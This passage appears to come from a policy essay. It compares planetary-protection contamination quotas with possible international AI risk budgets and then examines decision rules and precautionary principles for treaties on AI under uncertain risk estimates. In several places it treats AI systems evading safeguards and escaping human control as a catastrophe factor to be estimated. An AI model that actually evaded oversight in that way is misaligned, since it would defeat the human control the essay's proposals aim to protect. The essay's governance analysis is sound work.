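- I is the probability that the spacecraft hits the surface.
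- L is the probability that the organism gets out of the spacecraft alive.
- G is the probability that it then grows and multiplies.

The product is a good approximation only when it is much smaller than one.

Engineers could find evidence for most of these factors. They counted microbes on samples of a spacecraft's surface and exposed other microbes to heat, vacuum and radiation. To estimate L, Boeing put microbes inside pellets of spacecraft material, then smashed some at high speed and sandblasted others. But G depended on conditions on Mars that nobody had measured, such as whether liquid water ever appeared there.

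The first five factors multiplied together give the average number of living organisms that a mission releases. For a Viking mission, that number had to be at most 0.0001 / G. The table shows the resulting limit for several values of G that American scientific committees recommended.

| Recommended value of G | Where on Mars | Organisms a Viking mission could release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (1970) | Whole planet | 1 |
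| 1 in 10 million (1978) | Polar ice caps | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million (1978) | Below the surface, away from the poles | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion (1978) | Top 6 centimetres, away from the poles | 1 million |

At most sites on the surface, the permitted number of organisms rose a millionfold in eight years while the limit stayed the same. According to the National Research Council, estimates of G varied by as much as a factor of ten billion between 1964 and 1978. By comparison, the medians of the two groups in the AI study differed by a factor of 250.

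The 1978 values came from a committee that NASA had asked to settle the matter after the Viking landers sent back data. The committee thought growth was extremely unlikely but not impossible, and that NASA needed some number to decide how thoroughly to clean its spacecraft. It reluctantly recommended a value below one in ten billion for most of the Martian surface, "for these purposes, and these purposes alone". No Mars mission flew under those recommendations.

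An AI budget would contain a factor much like G, such as the probability that a system which has escaped human control goes on to cause a catastrophe. Developers can test how often a model evades its safeguards, but they can't test how often an escaped system would cause a catastrophe. A country that found its share too small could therefore try to persuade the others to accept a lower value for that factor instead of renegotiating the limit. To prevent this, the treaty would have to fix the value, or at least specify who may change it and on what evidence.

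### Microbes that live or die together

The formula adds up the risks from individual microbes, so it has the same safety margin as the sum over ten countries. Harrison and North argued in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models* (1973) that this margin could be enormous. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that Mars is so hospitable that any microbe would thrive, and that otherwise every microbe would die. If a spacecraft releases 1,000 microbes, the formula gives a 10% probability of contamination. The true probability is still one in 10,000, because the microbes either all thrive or all die.

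Harrison and North thought the truth lay between this case and full independence. In their illustration, the probability of contamination rises with the number of microbes but levels off at 1%, the chance that Mars can be contaminated at all. *New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars* describes a revised method along these lines, which put each Viking lander's probability of contaminating Mars at six in a million, about a seventeenth of its allocation.

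The risks from different countries' AI programmes probably depend on each other too. If advanced systems tend to resist human control, they may do so wherever people build them. In that case, ten countries with a 0.1% risk each could have a combined risk well below 1%, and a country might reasonably complain that the budget restricted it unnecessarily. To allow larger shares, the negotiators would have to agree on how strongly the risks are linked, which they don't have to do if they just add the shares.

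Harrison and North also questioned whether experts can judge such small probabilities. Would an expert who gives an event a one in a million chance really rather bet on being dealt a royal flush in five-card poker, which has a chance of about 1.5 in a million? Harrison and North suggested breaking rare events down into steps with more familiar probabilities.

They allowed that COSPAR's members might not have meant a real probability, and may only have wanted the result of the agreed formula to stay below the agreed number. The result would then be one possible index of the danger among many, and would matter only because the members had agreed on it. Such an index is useful to reviewers because two teams with the same inputs will get the same answer. But a country can meet the limit and still be dangerous, or exceed it and be safe.

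### The Soviet share

The quota also depended on what the Soviet Union did. Murray, Davies and Eckman (1967), in *Planetary Contamination II*, argued that American restraint could not push the probability of contamination below the level that Soviet missions had already created, so stricter American rules would cost a great deal and achieve almost nothing. They proposed that COSPAR first estimate how many living microbes Soviet spacecraft had taken to Mars and Venus and how many more they would take in the next decade. The American contribution could then be a fixed fraction of the Soviet one.

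But the Soviet Union had not said enough about how it sterilised two of its spacecraft, Zond 2 and Venus 3. Murray and his co-authors wanted every effort made to get the details. If that failed, they saw no logical alternative to loosening the American rules.

Sagan and colleagues opposed abandoning the standards. They thought several of the relevant probabilities were uncertain by a factor of 100 or more, and that when experts legitimately disagree, those who want weaker standards should have to prove their case. Russell takes the same position on AI companies. This argument doesn't answer the point about the Soviet Union, though. If one party's risk is 2% and another cuts its own from 0.1% to 0.01%, the total falls only from about 2.1% to about 2%.

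### Categories instead of a quota

By 1981 the United States was having trouble applying the quota. Barengoltz and colleagues, three of whom worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reported that each new project had to negotiate its own requirements and parameter values, and often asked for waivers. With the latest values of G, missions to the outer planets needed no precautions, yet scientific bodies still recommended some. The laboratory proposed removing all mention of the probability of contamination from the basic policy.

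The new approach, which COSPAR adopted in 1984, sorted missions into five categories by their destination and what they would do there. Missions to places of no biological interest had no requirements, while those that might accidentally hit a more interesting planet required reports. Orbiters and landers bound for places where life might exist also required measures such as cleanroom assembly, and missions that brought samples back to Earth had the strictest rules. According to Tennen, the change eliminated the overall limit. Proposals to regulate AI systems by their capabilities would similarly replace a probability with categories.

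A task group set up in 1990 to review the rules for Mars wanted to go further and abandon the calculation. In the National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report*, the group multiplied the 1978 value of G by plausible values for the other factors and got a probability of about one in 100 trillion per microbe. At that probability, a lander could have carried 100 billion microbes and still met the old limit of one in 1,000. The group presented this result to show that multiplying so many uncertain probabilities together had little value.

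Categories are much easier to check. Under the current policy, COSPAR (2026), an ordinary Mars lander may carry at most 500,000 bacterial spores. To count them, technicians heat samples to 80°C for 15 minutes and see what grows on a standard jelly over three days. Another laboratory can repeat the test, and the result shows whether the spacecraft meets the limit. The count misses most kinds of microbe, because perhaps 99% of them don't grow under these conditions, but it misses them in the same way at every laboratory.

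The spore limits still depend on an assumed probability of growth, G. If 500,000 spores all reached the Martian surface alive, the risk of contamination would stay below one in 10,000 only if G were below one in five billion. The National Research Council pointed out that any cap on microbes implies such an assumption if the policy aims to keep contamination improbable. COSPAR traces its spore limits to a calculation based on a one in 10,000 probability of suitable conditions for growth. With a category, experts argue about the growth probability when they write the rule, and engineers can then apply it for decades without reopening the argument. This keeps the rule stable, but if the assumption is wrong, every mission that complies will have the same error.

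### Europa and the return of the calculation

In 2000, a National Research Council committee revived the probability limit for Europa, a moon of Jupiter that probably has an ocean beneath its ice. The committee couldn't agree on how to fit Europa into the categories, so it recommended that each mission have less than a one in 10,000 chance of ever putting a living microbe into the ocean.

In the National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions to Icy Solar System Bodies* (2012), a second committee traced this number, one in 10,000, back to 1964. It found no record of why COSPAR had chosen it and couldn't come up with a quantitative reason of its own. The committee kept the number anyway, partly because the Viking missions and Juno, a mission to Jupiter, had shown that engineers could comply with it.

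The Europa criterion applies to each mission, so countries don't have to divide a quota, but the total risk depends on how many missions they send. The committee assumed 1,000 years of exploration. At one mission per decade, countries would send 100 missions, and by the addition rule the total risk would be at most 1%. At one mission a year, the bound would rise to 10% even if every mission complied. An AI treaty that set a limit for each model or project would also leave the total risk uncapped, and the number of AI models can grow much faster than the number of Jupiter missions.

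The 2000 committee used a sample calculation to show how to check compliance. It divided microbes into four classes by how well they resist radiation and multiplied seven factors for each class, including survival of the flight, survival of the radiation near Europa, and the chance of landing where surface ice exchanges material with the ocean. The total was 3.8 in 100,000, which is below the criterion by a factor of about 2.6.

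One of the 2012 committee's two objections to the method was that nobody could confidently estimate most of the factors, even to within a few orders of magnitude. The possible exception was the chance of landing at an active site, which scientists can estimate from the geology. A threefold error in any of the other factors would have been enough to turn a pass into a failure.

The other objection was that the factors depend on each other. Suppose the flight kills 999 of every 1,000 microbes, and the radiation near Europa would kill 999 of every 1,000 that hadn't been through the flight. Multiplying the two survival rates gives one in a million. But the microbes that survive the flight tend to be the radiation-resistant ones, so most of them may survive near Europa as well, and the true figure could be closer to one in 1,000.

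Adding up risks gives a valid upper bound on the total risk even if the risks are linked. But multiplying the failure rates of several protections can give a figure that is far too low if the protections tend to fail together, as Butler and Finelli warned about separately written programs. A government that calculated its share of an AI risk budget by multiplying its safeguards' failure rates could therefore report much less risk than it posed, and the total for all countries would then be too low as well.

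COSPAR's version of the formula also allowed teams to add factors. Juno met the criterion only after its team included the probability that microbes would survive a high-speed crash into Europa. This was legitimate, since the team based its figure on simulations of such impacts. But a probability is never more than one, so an extra factor can't raise the result. Only teams that are over a limit therefore have a reason to look for more factors.

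### Seven yes-or-no questions

In place of the product, the National Research Council's 2012 committee proposed a decision tree. Planners would ask whether current data indicate each of the following:

1. The destination has no liquid water.
2. It lacks a chemical element that life from Earth needs.
3. Its physical conditions are beyond the known extremes for life from Earth.
4. It has no accessible source of chemical energy.
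5. The probability that the spacecraft touches a habitable environment within 1,000 years is below one in 10,000.
6. A lack of complex nutrients would stop microbes from surviving there after radiation and drying had damaged them.
7. Heating the spacecraft to 60°C for five hours would kill every kind of microbe that could multiply there.

One "yes" exempts the mission from further precautions other than routine cleaning. If the "yes" is to the last question, engineers must also do the heating that question describes. If every answer is "no", they must heat the whole spacecraft to more than 110°C for 30 hours. If the spacecraft can't withstand that, the agency may have to cancel the mission.

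The tree requires at least one reason for safety to be sufficient by itself, so a team cannot combine several doubtful factors into a reassuring number. A reviewer can also see which reason the decision rests on. But a team gets no credit for several moderately good protections, even if they are independent.

The tree doesn't remove uncertainty. The fifth question still contains the unexplained figure of one in 10,000, and the phrase "current data indicate" depends on a scientific consensus that may not exist. Each question also adds a chance of error. If the correct answer to all seven is "no", and each has a 1% chance of being wrongly answered "yes", the chance of wrongly releasing the mission could be as high as 7%. For AI, a panel of sceptics and concerned specialists would probably disagree on any important question, such as whether a system is unable to escape control.

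### COSPAR's current policy

COSPAR approved its current policy in November 2025. The policy is voluntary and keeps two earlier limits on the probability of contamination. By default, the probability of contaminating a planet should be at most one in 1,000 during the period of exploration, which lasts at least 50 years after a mission arrives. For icy worlds such as Europa, the limit is one in 10,000 over 1,000 years.

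For icy worlds, the first test is now about temperature. No known organism from Earth can reproduce below −28°C, so a mission qualifies for the lighter category if its team shows that the probability of any part of the spacecraft reaching somewhere warmer within 1,000 years is below one in 10,000. Scientists working on JUICE, a mission to Jupiter's moon Ganymede, calculated that material from a crash would take at least 7,000 years to get deep enough to be that warm. This calculation relies on geology, much like the factor that the 2012 committee trusted most, and doesn't require estimating how well a microbe would grow.

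Missions to Europa will probably not pass the simpler test, because water may lie close to the surface. Their teams still have to estimate how many microbes are aboard at launch and how many would survive each stage, using conservative values where knowledge is poor. COSPAR has therefore kept the multiplication of estimates that the 2012 committee wanted to abandon, but only for missions that fail the simpler test. *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (Cowing, 2024) summarises one such assessment, for NASA's Europa Clipper. COSPAR prescribes no format for the calculation, so two teams could assess the same spacecraft differently.

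### What would carry over to AI

Under the planetary contamination quota, NASA had to assess each mission before launch, when it could still clean the spacecraft, change its route or cancel the flight. A similar rule for AI could require a country to show, before starting each project, that the project fits within its share of the limit. The country's own conduct would affect the result of each assessment.

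They could also convert the probability into something inspectors can count, as the spore limit does. That limit works because experts agreed on a standard test and a number. The experts took two decades to get from the 1964 limits to the categories, and during that time the Viking landers measured the surface of Mars. AI experts would have to agree on a test without anything comparable to a first visit.

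COSPAR's limits protect the search for life on other worlds, and its members could accept a number that nobody could justify as long as engineers could meet it. But the industry's ability to comply is a poor reason for choosing a limit on the probability of a catastrophe that might kill everyone.

Only two countries sent spacecraft to Mars in the 1960s, and a rocket launch is hard to hide. Many companies build AI systems, and anybody who obtains a copy of a model can run or modify it, so a budget would need shares for parties that nobody has identified. One country's spacecraft also had little effect on the contamination risk from the other's, so the sum of the national shares covered nearly the whole risk. With AI, a reckless programme in one country could push others to hurry, and J might be the largest term in the sum.

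Rival countries would be more tempted to exceed their shares of an AI risk budget than their shares of COSPAR's contamination budget. Skipping sterilisation saved a country time and money but gave it little power over its rivals, whereas exceeding its AI share might give it a military or economic lead. The proposal to tie the American contribution to the Soviet one would be especially dangerous if applied to AI, because the more risk the most reckless country took, the more every other country would be allowed to take.

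## Deciding when the range runs from below the limit to above it

A panel's range of estimates may run from below the limit to above it, whether the limit covers the whole world or one country's share. Comparing the range with the limit then doesn't settle whether the risk is within the limit. The parties need a decision rule, a procedure that uses the credal set to choose among the options.

Suppose they have three options for the next decade: continue developing AI at the present pace, slow down, or stop. Continuing brings benefits worth 20 units, slowing brings 10 and stopping brings none, while a catastrophe costs 1,000. The panel puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% to 25% if they continue, 0.05% to 5% if they slow down, and zero if they stop. For any particular estimate of the risk, an option's expected value is

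benefit − 1,000 × risk

| Option | Risk | Expected value at the lowest risk | Expected value at the highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.1% to 25% | 19 | −230 |
| Slow down | 0.05% to 5% | 9.5 | −40 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Panel members who see more risk in continuing also see more risk in slowing. The credal set contains the most optimistic view, the most pessimistic view and every weighted average of the two. For both options, the range runs from below the illustrative 1% limit to above it, so a state could defend either one by citing a panel member whose estimate for it is below the limit.

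### Judging each option by its worst case

Under maximin expected utility, you find each option's lowest expected value across the credal set and choose the option for which this is highest:

choose the x that maximises min E(x), with the minimum taken over the credal set

The lowest values here are −230, −40 and 0, so the parties stop.

People often choose in a way that fits this rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn that holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. Maximin fits both, because the lowest possible chance of winning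 is one third for red and zero for blue, and two thirds for "blue or yellow" and one third for "red or yellow".

Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* gives the conditions a person's choices must meet to fit the rule. The most distinctive condition is that if you prefer option f to option g, you must also prefer a coin toss between f and a fixed prize to a coin toss between g and the same prize. Ordinary expected utility theory requires this even when the prize is uncertain, but Gilboa and Schmeidler don't, because mixing two uncertain options can cancel the uncertainty. For example, a coin toss between betting on blue and betting on yellow wins with probability one third, whatever the mix of blue and yellow in the urn.

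The rule is so cautious that it gives up large benefits. If continuing brought 200 units instead of 20, its worst case would be −50 and the parties would still stop. They would also stop if better safeguards cut the highest estimate for slowing from 5% to 1.1%. As with a limit on the upper probability, the most pessimistic panel member's estimate determines the decision.

### Weighting the worst case and the best

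In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed counting the best case as well, in a discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). Each option's score is

α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

where α is a number from zero to one. An α of one gives maximin. An α of zero gives the opposite rule, one of several that Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares, which looks only at the best case and here selects continuing. In between, the scores are:

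- Continue: 19 − 249α
- Slow down: 9.5 − 49.5α
- Stop: 0

Continuing scores highest when α, the weight on the worst case, is below about 0.05. Slowing scores highest from there up to about 0.19, and stopping scores highest above that. Giving the worst case a fifth of the weight is therefore enough to favor stopping, which doesn't take much pessimism.

In this example, α works like a weight on the more pessimistic experts, because their estimates are the worst case for both risky options. A government that sets α at 0.1 makes the same choice as one that gives the highest estimates a weight of 0.1 and the lowest a weight of 0.9, then maximises the ordinary mean. Negotiators who couldn't agree on how to weight the sceptics and the concerned specialists would have the same argument over α.

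Evidence about AI can't settle the value of α. Hope, Kosheleva and Kreinovich note in *What If We Only Know Hurwicz's Optimism-Pessimism Parameter with Interval Uncertainty?* that it may differ from person to person. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, treats it as a value judgement about prudence. A treaty would also need to define α, because some writers use it for the weight on the best case and others for the weight on the worst. If the treaty specified only "α = 0.1", one reading would lead to slowing and the other to stopping.

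Hurwicz designed the criterion for complete ignorance, when no probabilities are available. He later published a revised version with Kenneth Arrow, *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (online edition 2011). Without probabilities, the worst case of any risky option is the catastrophe, with a value of −980 for continuing and −990 for slowing. Slowing then ranks below continuing at every value of α, because its only benefit is making the catastrophe less likely, and the calculation no longer includes likelihood. Even a range as wide as 0.1% to 25% is therefore much more useful than having no probabilities.

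### Permitting whatever some member of the set supports

Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, E-admissibility. An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected value under at least one member of the credal set. In the example, continuing is best if its risk is below about 1.3%, slowing is best if that risk is between 1.3% and 4.9%, and stopping is best if it is higher. The credal set has members in all three ranges, so all three options are E-admissible.

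In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast this rule with maximality, which forbids an option only if one particular alternative is better according to every member. The two rules agree here but would disagree if slowing brought only 4 units. Slowing would then not be the best option according to any member, so it would not be E-admissible. But it would still be better than continuing according to some members and better than stopping according to others, so maximality would allow it.

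Jon Williamson objects that such permissiveness leads to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is intended, because sets of probabilities are supposed to show when the evidence doesn't rank the options. In practice, a government that is allowed to do any of three things will do whichever it already wanted to do, rather than be paralysed.

Paying states to stop would help little unless the payments were large. If a state were indifferent between stopping and continuing, even the smallest payment would make stopping the better option. But when a panel disagrees about which option is best, a small payment may not end the disagreement. If the other parties paid a state 1 unit to stop, each option would still be best according to someone on the panel. Continuing would remain permissible until the payment reached 19 units, almost the whole benefit of continuing.

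*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if every member of the set supports it, and subjectively rational if it has the better worst case. In the example, no option beats another for every member. Stopping is subjectively rational, but a state that stops can't prove to another state that continuing is a mistake.

### Hill's confidence approach

The decision theorist Brian Hill thinks a single credal set is the wrong starting point. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2018), he argues that when two patients each have a two-thirds chance of a disease that requires invasive treatment, a doctor may reasonably be more cautious with the one whose test results conflict than with the one whose tests all agree. A credal set allows for this only crudely, because it treats each judgement as either held with full confidence or not held at all.

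Hill also argues that a set used with maximin mixes up beliefs and values. Suppose one government uses a range of 0.1% to 25% for the risk of continuing and another uses 0.1% to 0.9%. The second government may know more, or it may only be less cautious, and a treaty reviewer couldn't tell which from the range.

Hill replaces the single set with a nested series of sets, called a confidence ranking. He compares it to a scientific community, with the leading scientists at the centre, then all full professors, then all active researchers, and finally everyone in the field. The more of these groups share a judgement, the more confidence it deserves. Larger sets support fewer and vaguer judgements, but with more confidence. A cautiousness coefficient assigns one of the sets to each decision. Under Hill's principle, the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief needs before it may influence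 the decision, so higher stakes call for a larger set.

The parties still need a rule for choosing with the set they have picked. The table uses maximin, with invented inner sets.

| Confidence required | Risk of continuing | Risk of slowing | Worst case, continuing | Worst case, slowing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 0.23% | 10 | 7.7 | Continue |
| Medium | 0.5% to 4% | 0.13% to 0.83% | −20 | 1.7 | Slow down |
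| High | 0.1% to 25% | 0.05% to 5% | −230 | −40 | Stop |

This would suit a treaty in one respect. The experts supply the ranking and the governments choose the level of confidence, so the governments could fix that level before they saw any estimates. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) already reports its findings in a similar form. It has high confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air is "likely" to eventually warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C, but only medium confidence that the warming is "very likely" to be below 5°C. In *Climate Change Assessments*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill examine how governments could use such findings in a formal decision. On Hill's approach, a government that required high confidence could rely on the first finding but not the second.

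A critic recommended against the IPCC adopting this proposal to systematise its language, and the same three researchers replied in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (2025).

For AI, the approach has two weaknesses. The first is that a confidence ranking needs a centre, and the sceptics and the concerned specialists would each put their own estimate there. Hill has also worked on combining different people's rankings so that they compromise least on the beliefs they are surest of, but two groups that are both sure of themselves might compromise very little. The second is that the ranking may not change the decision, because hardly any stakes are higher than extinction. Hill's principle would presumably require using the largest set, and applying maximin to that set means stopping, just as it did without the ranking. A government that wanted to continue would reply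 that it is willing to rely on less certain beliefs. Since Hill regards that willingness as a matter of taste, his approach can't show that the government is wrong.

### What the parties would have to agree on

| Rule | What the parties must still fix | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | The credal set | Stop |
| Hurwicz | The credal set and α | Continue, slow or stop |
| E-admissibility | The credal set | All three permitted |
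| Hill, with maximin | The confidence ranking and the level required | Continue, slow or stop |

A treaty that only required states to make a rational decision given the panel's credal set would bind nobody, because each option is rational under some defensible decision rule. The treaty would have to specify one rule and the value of its parameter. A reviewer could then calculate whether a state that continued had violated the treaty.

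They would also have to agree on the harm a catastrophe would do. If it were below 50 units, continuing would have the higher expected value under every probability in the credal set. If it were above 20,000 units, a thousand times the benefit of continuing, stopping would have the higher expected value under every probability, and all the rules would give the same answer. People who count the loss of all future generations may well put the harm that high. For them the dispute about probabilities hardly matters, as long as stopping is free of risk.

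### Three jobs for a precautionary rule

Many environmental treaties avoid this arithmetic by using a precautionary rule, which requires protection against a possible serious harm before anyone has shown that the harm is real. People use the term "precautionary" for rules with quite different functions.

Some only rule out uncertainty as an excuse for delay. The best known is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for postponing cost-effective measures. Under such a rule, a state couldn't use disagreement within the panel to justify continuing. But it could still argue that slowing isn't cost-effective because it would cost the state 10 units. A reviewer would have to show that uncertainty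 was the state's real reason, which is very hard.

Other rules shift the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists, puts the burden on whoever proposes an activity instead of on the public. Stuart Russell's demand that companies prove their systems safe does the same. In the example, developers would have to show that the risk of continuing is at most 1%. They would fail as long as the concerned specialists still put it at 25%, and without a licence they could not continue. Compliance with such a rule is easier to review, because an inspector can check whether a company has a licence. The outcome then depends on the standard of proof and on who has to be convinced.

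The most demanding rules mandate action. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), defends maximin for a limited class of cases, using conditions he takes from John Rawls:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes they could not accept.

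Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so a far-fetched story about disaster isn't enough to trigger the rule.

AI arguably meets the first condition, and it clearly meets the third if extinction is a realistic outcome. States would disagree about whether it meets the second. A rich country at peace might give up 20 units without much regret, but a country that expects AI to cure its sick or protect it from a stronger neighbour cares a great deal about them, so Gardiner's argument gives it no reason to stop.

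The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of broad precautionary rules, accepts a narrower one in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007). He argues that regulators should take catastrophic risks seriously even when they are improbable, and that it can make sense to pay more than the expected loss to avoid them, as people do when they buy insurance. If a government's best estimate of the risk from continuing is 1%, continuing is worth 10 units and slowing down is worth 7.7. A government willing to give up 2.3 units to cut the risk from 1% to 0.23% would slow down. Sunstein allows for stronger measures when nobody can estimate the probability, but he still wants regulators to consider the costs and dangers those measures create.

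Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) requires proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency means that the version of the rule that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

### Whether precaution forbids everything

Steel's consistency requirement answers an objection that Sunstein made in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a rule against risky actions forbids every option, because every option carries some risk, including regulation and doing nothing. For example, stopping AI might delay a vaccine that would have ended a pandemic, or let a country that ignores the treaty take the lead in AI.

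Suppose that stopping is not safe, as the example has assumed so far, and that the most pessimistic expert sees a 6% chance that a secret project causes a catastrophe if the parties stop. A rule that forbids every option whose risk might exceed 1% then forbids all three options, as does a limit on the upper probability. Maximin doesn't have this problem, because it compares worst cases instead of vetoing options. The worst cases are now −230 for continuing, −40 for slowing and −60 for stopping, so the parties slow down. The objection therefore defeats precaution when it is used to veto options, but not when it is used to rank them.

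Defenders of precaution can also count only catastrophic harms. Lost profits and late products are then excluded, so the rule no longer forbids everything. This works well for many chemicals, where one side fears mass poisoning and the other fears higher prices, but less well for AI, where people on both sides warn of catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI is the best defence against engineered pandemics can use the same rule to argue against stopping AI development.

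Steel applies the same standard of evidence to both dangers. If a plausible mechanism is enough to count AI escaping control as a threat, it must also be enough to count a secret project as one. On that standard, a ban in one country would probably fail the consistency test. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

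A global ban with inspections has a better chance of passing the consistency test. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that would find the world's AI chips, monitor their use and prohibit the largest training runs. They admit that a covert project might still succeed and that the monitoring could help authoritarian governments, but argue that racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous on both counts. States would have to compare these risks using estimates no better than the ones they started with, so the test identifies which risks to compare but not which is greater.

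The same proposal shows what efficiency might mean in practice. If the existing chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would instead let the chips keep running existing models under supervision. This is cheaper and keeps the benefits of current AI, but a country that cheated could move much faster.

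Their main argument for a halt is that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, which they call unacceptable. This argument doesn't depend on precaution, because with the example's values, anyone who accepted 10% for continuing would favour stopping just by comparing expected values. A precautionary rule matters for the governments that a treaty has to persuade, which are those that don't accept the 10%.

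### The Statement on Superintelligence

The most prominent precautionary proposal for AI contains no probability. It is a statement launched on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and signed by public figures including Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry, as reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably". More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

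The signatories disagree about whether the statement sets a burden of proof or calls for a ban. Russell, who signed it, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. That would be a burden of proof, which a developer could meet. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The wording fits the second reading better, because even if a company proved its system safe to every scientist, the prohibition would remain until the public agreed. The phrase "not lifted before" also sets only a minimum, so a government could keep the ban after both conditions were met without contradicting the statement.

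The proposal's main strength is that, by default, nobody may build superintelligence while the experts disagree. E-admissibility would instead let each state do as it likes. States could still develop other AI under the proposal, so they would keep some of the benefits that stopping gives up in the example.

Enforcing the prohibition would first require a definition of superintelligence. Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while Scher and colleagues define it as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A system could meet the first definition years before the second. Scher and colleagues' proposal can be enforced without either definition because it prohibits training runs above a fixed amount of computation, which inspectors can measure.

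The conditions for lifting the prohibition are harder to check. "Broad scientific consensus" doesn't specify who counts as a scientist, how many of them must agree, or which project they are judging. "Safely" is also undefined. Hardly any scientist would say that superintelligence carries no risk, so a survey would have to ask something like whether the risk from a named project is at most 1% over ten years. The parties would have to negotiate that number, which is again a probability limit.

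Suppose they did, and defined a broad consensus as 90% of a panel. The condition would then be met when the 90th percentile of the members' estimates was at or below 1%. On a panel like the one in the 2023 study, with eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants, at least 20 of the 22 would have to put the probability at 1% or lower. Even if every sceptic did, nine of the concerned participants would have to as well, and that group's median estimate was still 20% after eight weeks of argument. Good evidence might change their minds, but some of the most relevant evidence would come from building the system that the treaty prohibits.

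Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that rely less on opinion, including a development project under global monitoring and a field of alignment research with a record of solving problems over several years. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. An outsider could verify both conditions to some extent. But a record with weaker systems might not carry over to stronger ones, and Scher and colleagues also list an established consensus that alignment methods work for superintelligence. They leave the details open to debate. An executive council that starts with only the United States and China would govern their treaty, so those two countries might decide when the evidence was good enough.

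The institute's own figures on public support leave a lot of room for interpretation. In its American poll, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the 95% could include people who have no opinion, or who reject unregulated development but still want their country to build superintelligence first. A developer could just as easily write a question that produced strong support for going ahead. The poll also covered only one country, whereas superintelligence would affect everyone.

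A treaty could turn both conditions into a procedure that outsiders could check at every step. It could, for example, name the bodies that appoint the panel, fix the wording of the survey, require 90% agreement in two consecutive years, and then require a vote in each party's legislature. A state that went ahead early would plainly be in breach. The parties would still need a probability limit to define "safely", but only to decide when to lift the prohibition. Until then, the prohibition would bind them no matter how widely the estimates differed.

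## Testing rules across many simulated futures

Parties that don't want to stop AI development altogether need a policy that both the sceptics and the concerned specialists could accept. Planners usually start with a forecast and pick the policy that suits it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that under deep uncertainty, planners who do this either can't agree on the assumptions and do nothing, or agree on them and choose a plan that fails when the world departs from the forecast.

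In robust decision-making, analysts start by testing each policy in many simulated futures, then prefer the policies that do acceptably in most of them. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the method.

### How the method works

The analysis goes roughly as follows:

1. The analysts list the policies, the uncertain quantities, the models that connect policies to outcomes, and the measures of success.
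2. They give each uncertain quantity a range instead of a best estimate, and generate hundreds or thousands of futures, each with its own combination of values.
3. They run every policy in every future and record whether it succeeds.
4. They look for a simple description of the conditions in which a policy fails.
5. They revise the policy to cope with those conditions and run it again.

The three options from the earlier example are enough to show this: continuing AI development (worth 20 units over the decade), slowing down (worth 10) and stopping (worth none). The risk of catastrophe from continuing varies across futures from 0.1% to 25%, and the risk from slowing down rises with it from 0.05% to 5%. A policy succeeds if its risk is at most 1% and its benefits are at least 5 units.

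Stopping then fails in every future, because it has no benefits. Continuing succeeds only in futures where its risk is at most 1%. Slowing succeeds in every future where the risk of continuing would be at most 4.9%. The analysts now only have to judge whether the risk of continuing is above or below 4.9%, which is easier than estimating it exactly. In a real study, many quantities would vary at once, and the description of the failures might combine several, such as a high risk and a rival who catches up within a year.

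### Plans with signposts

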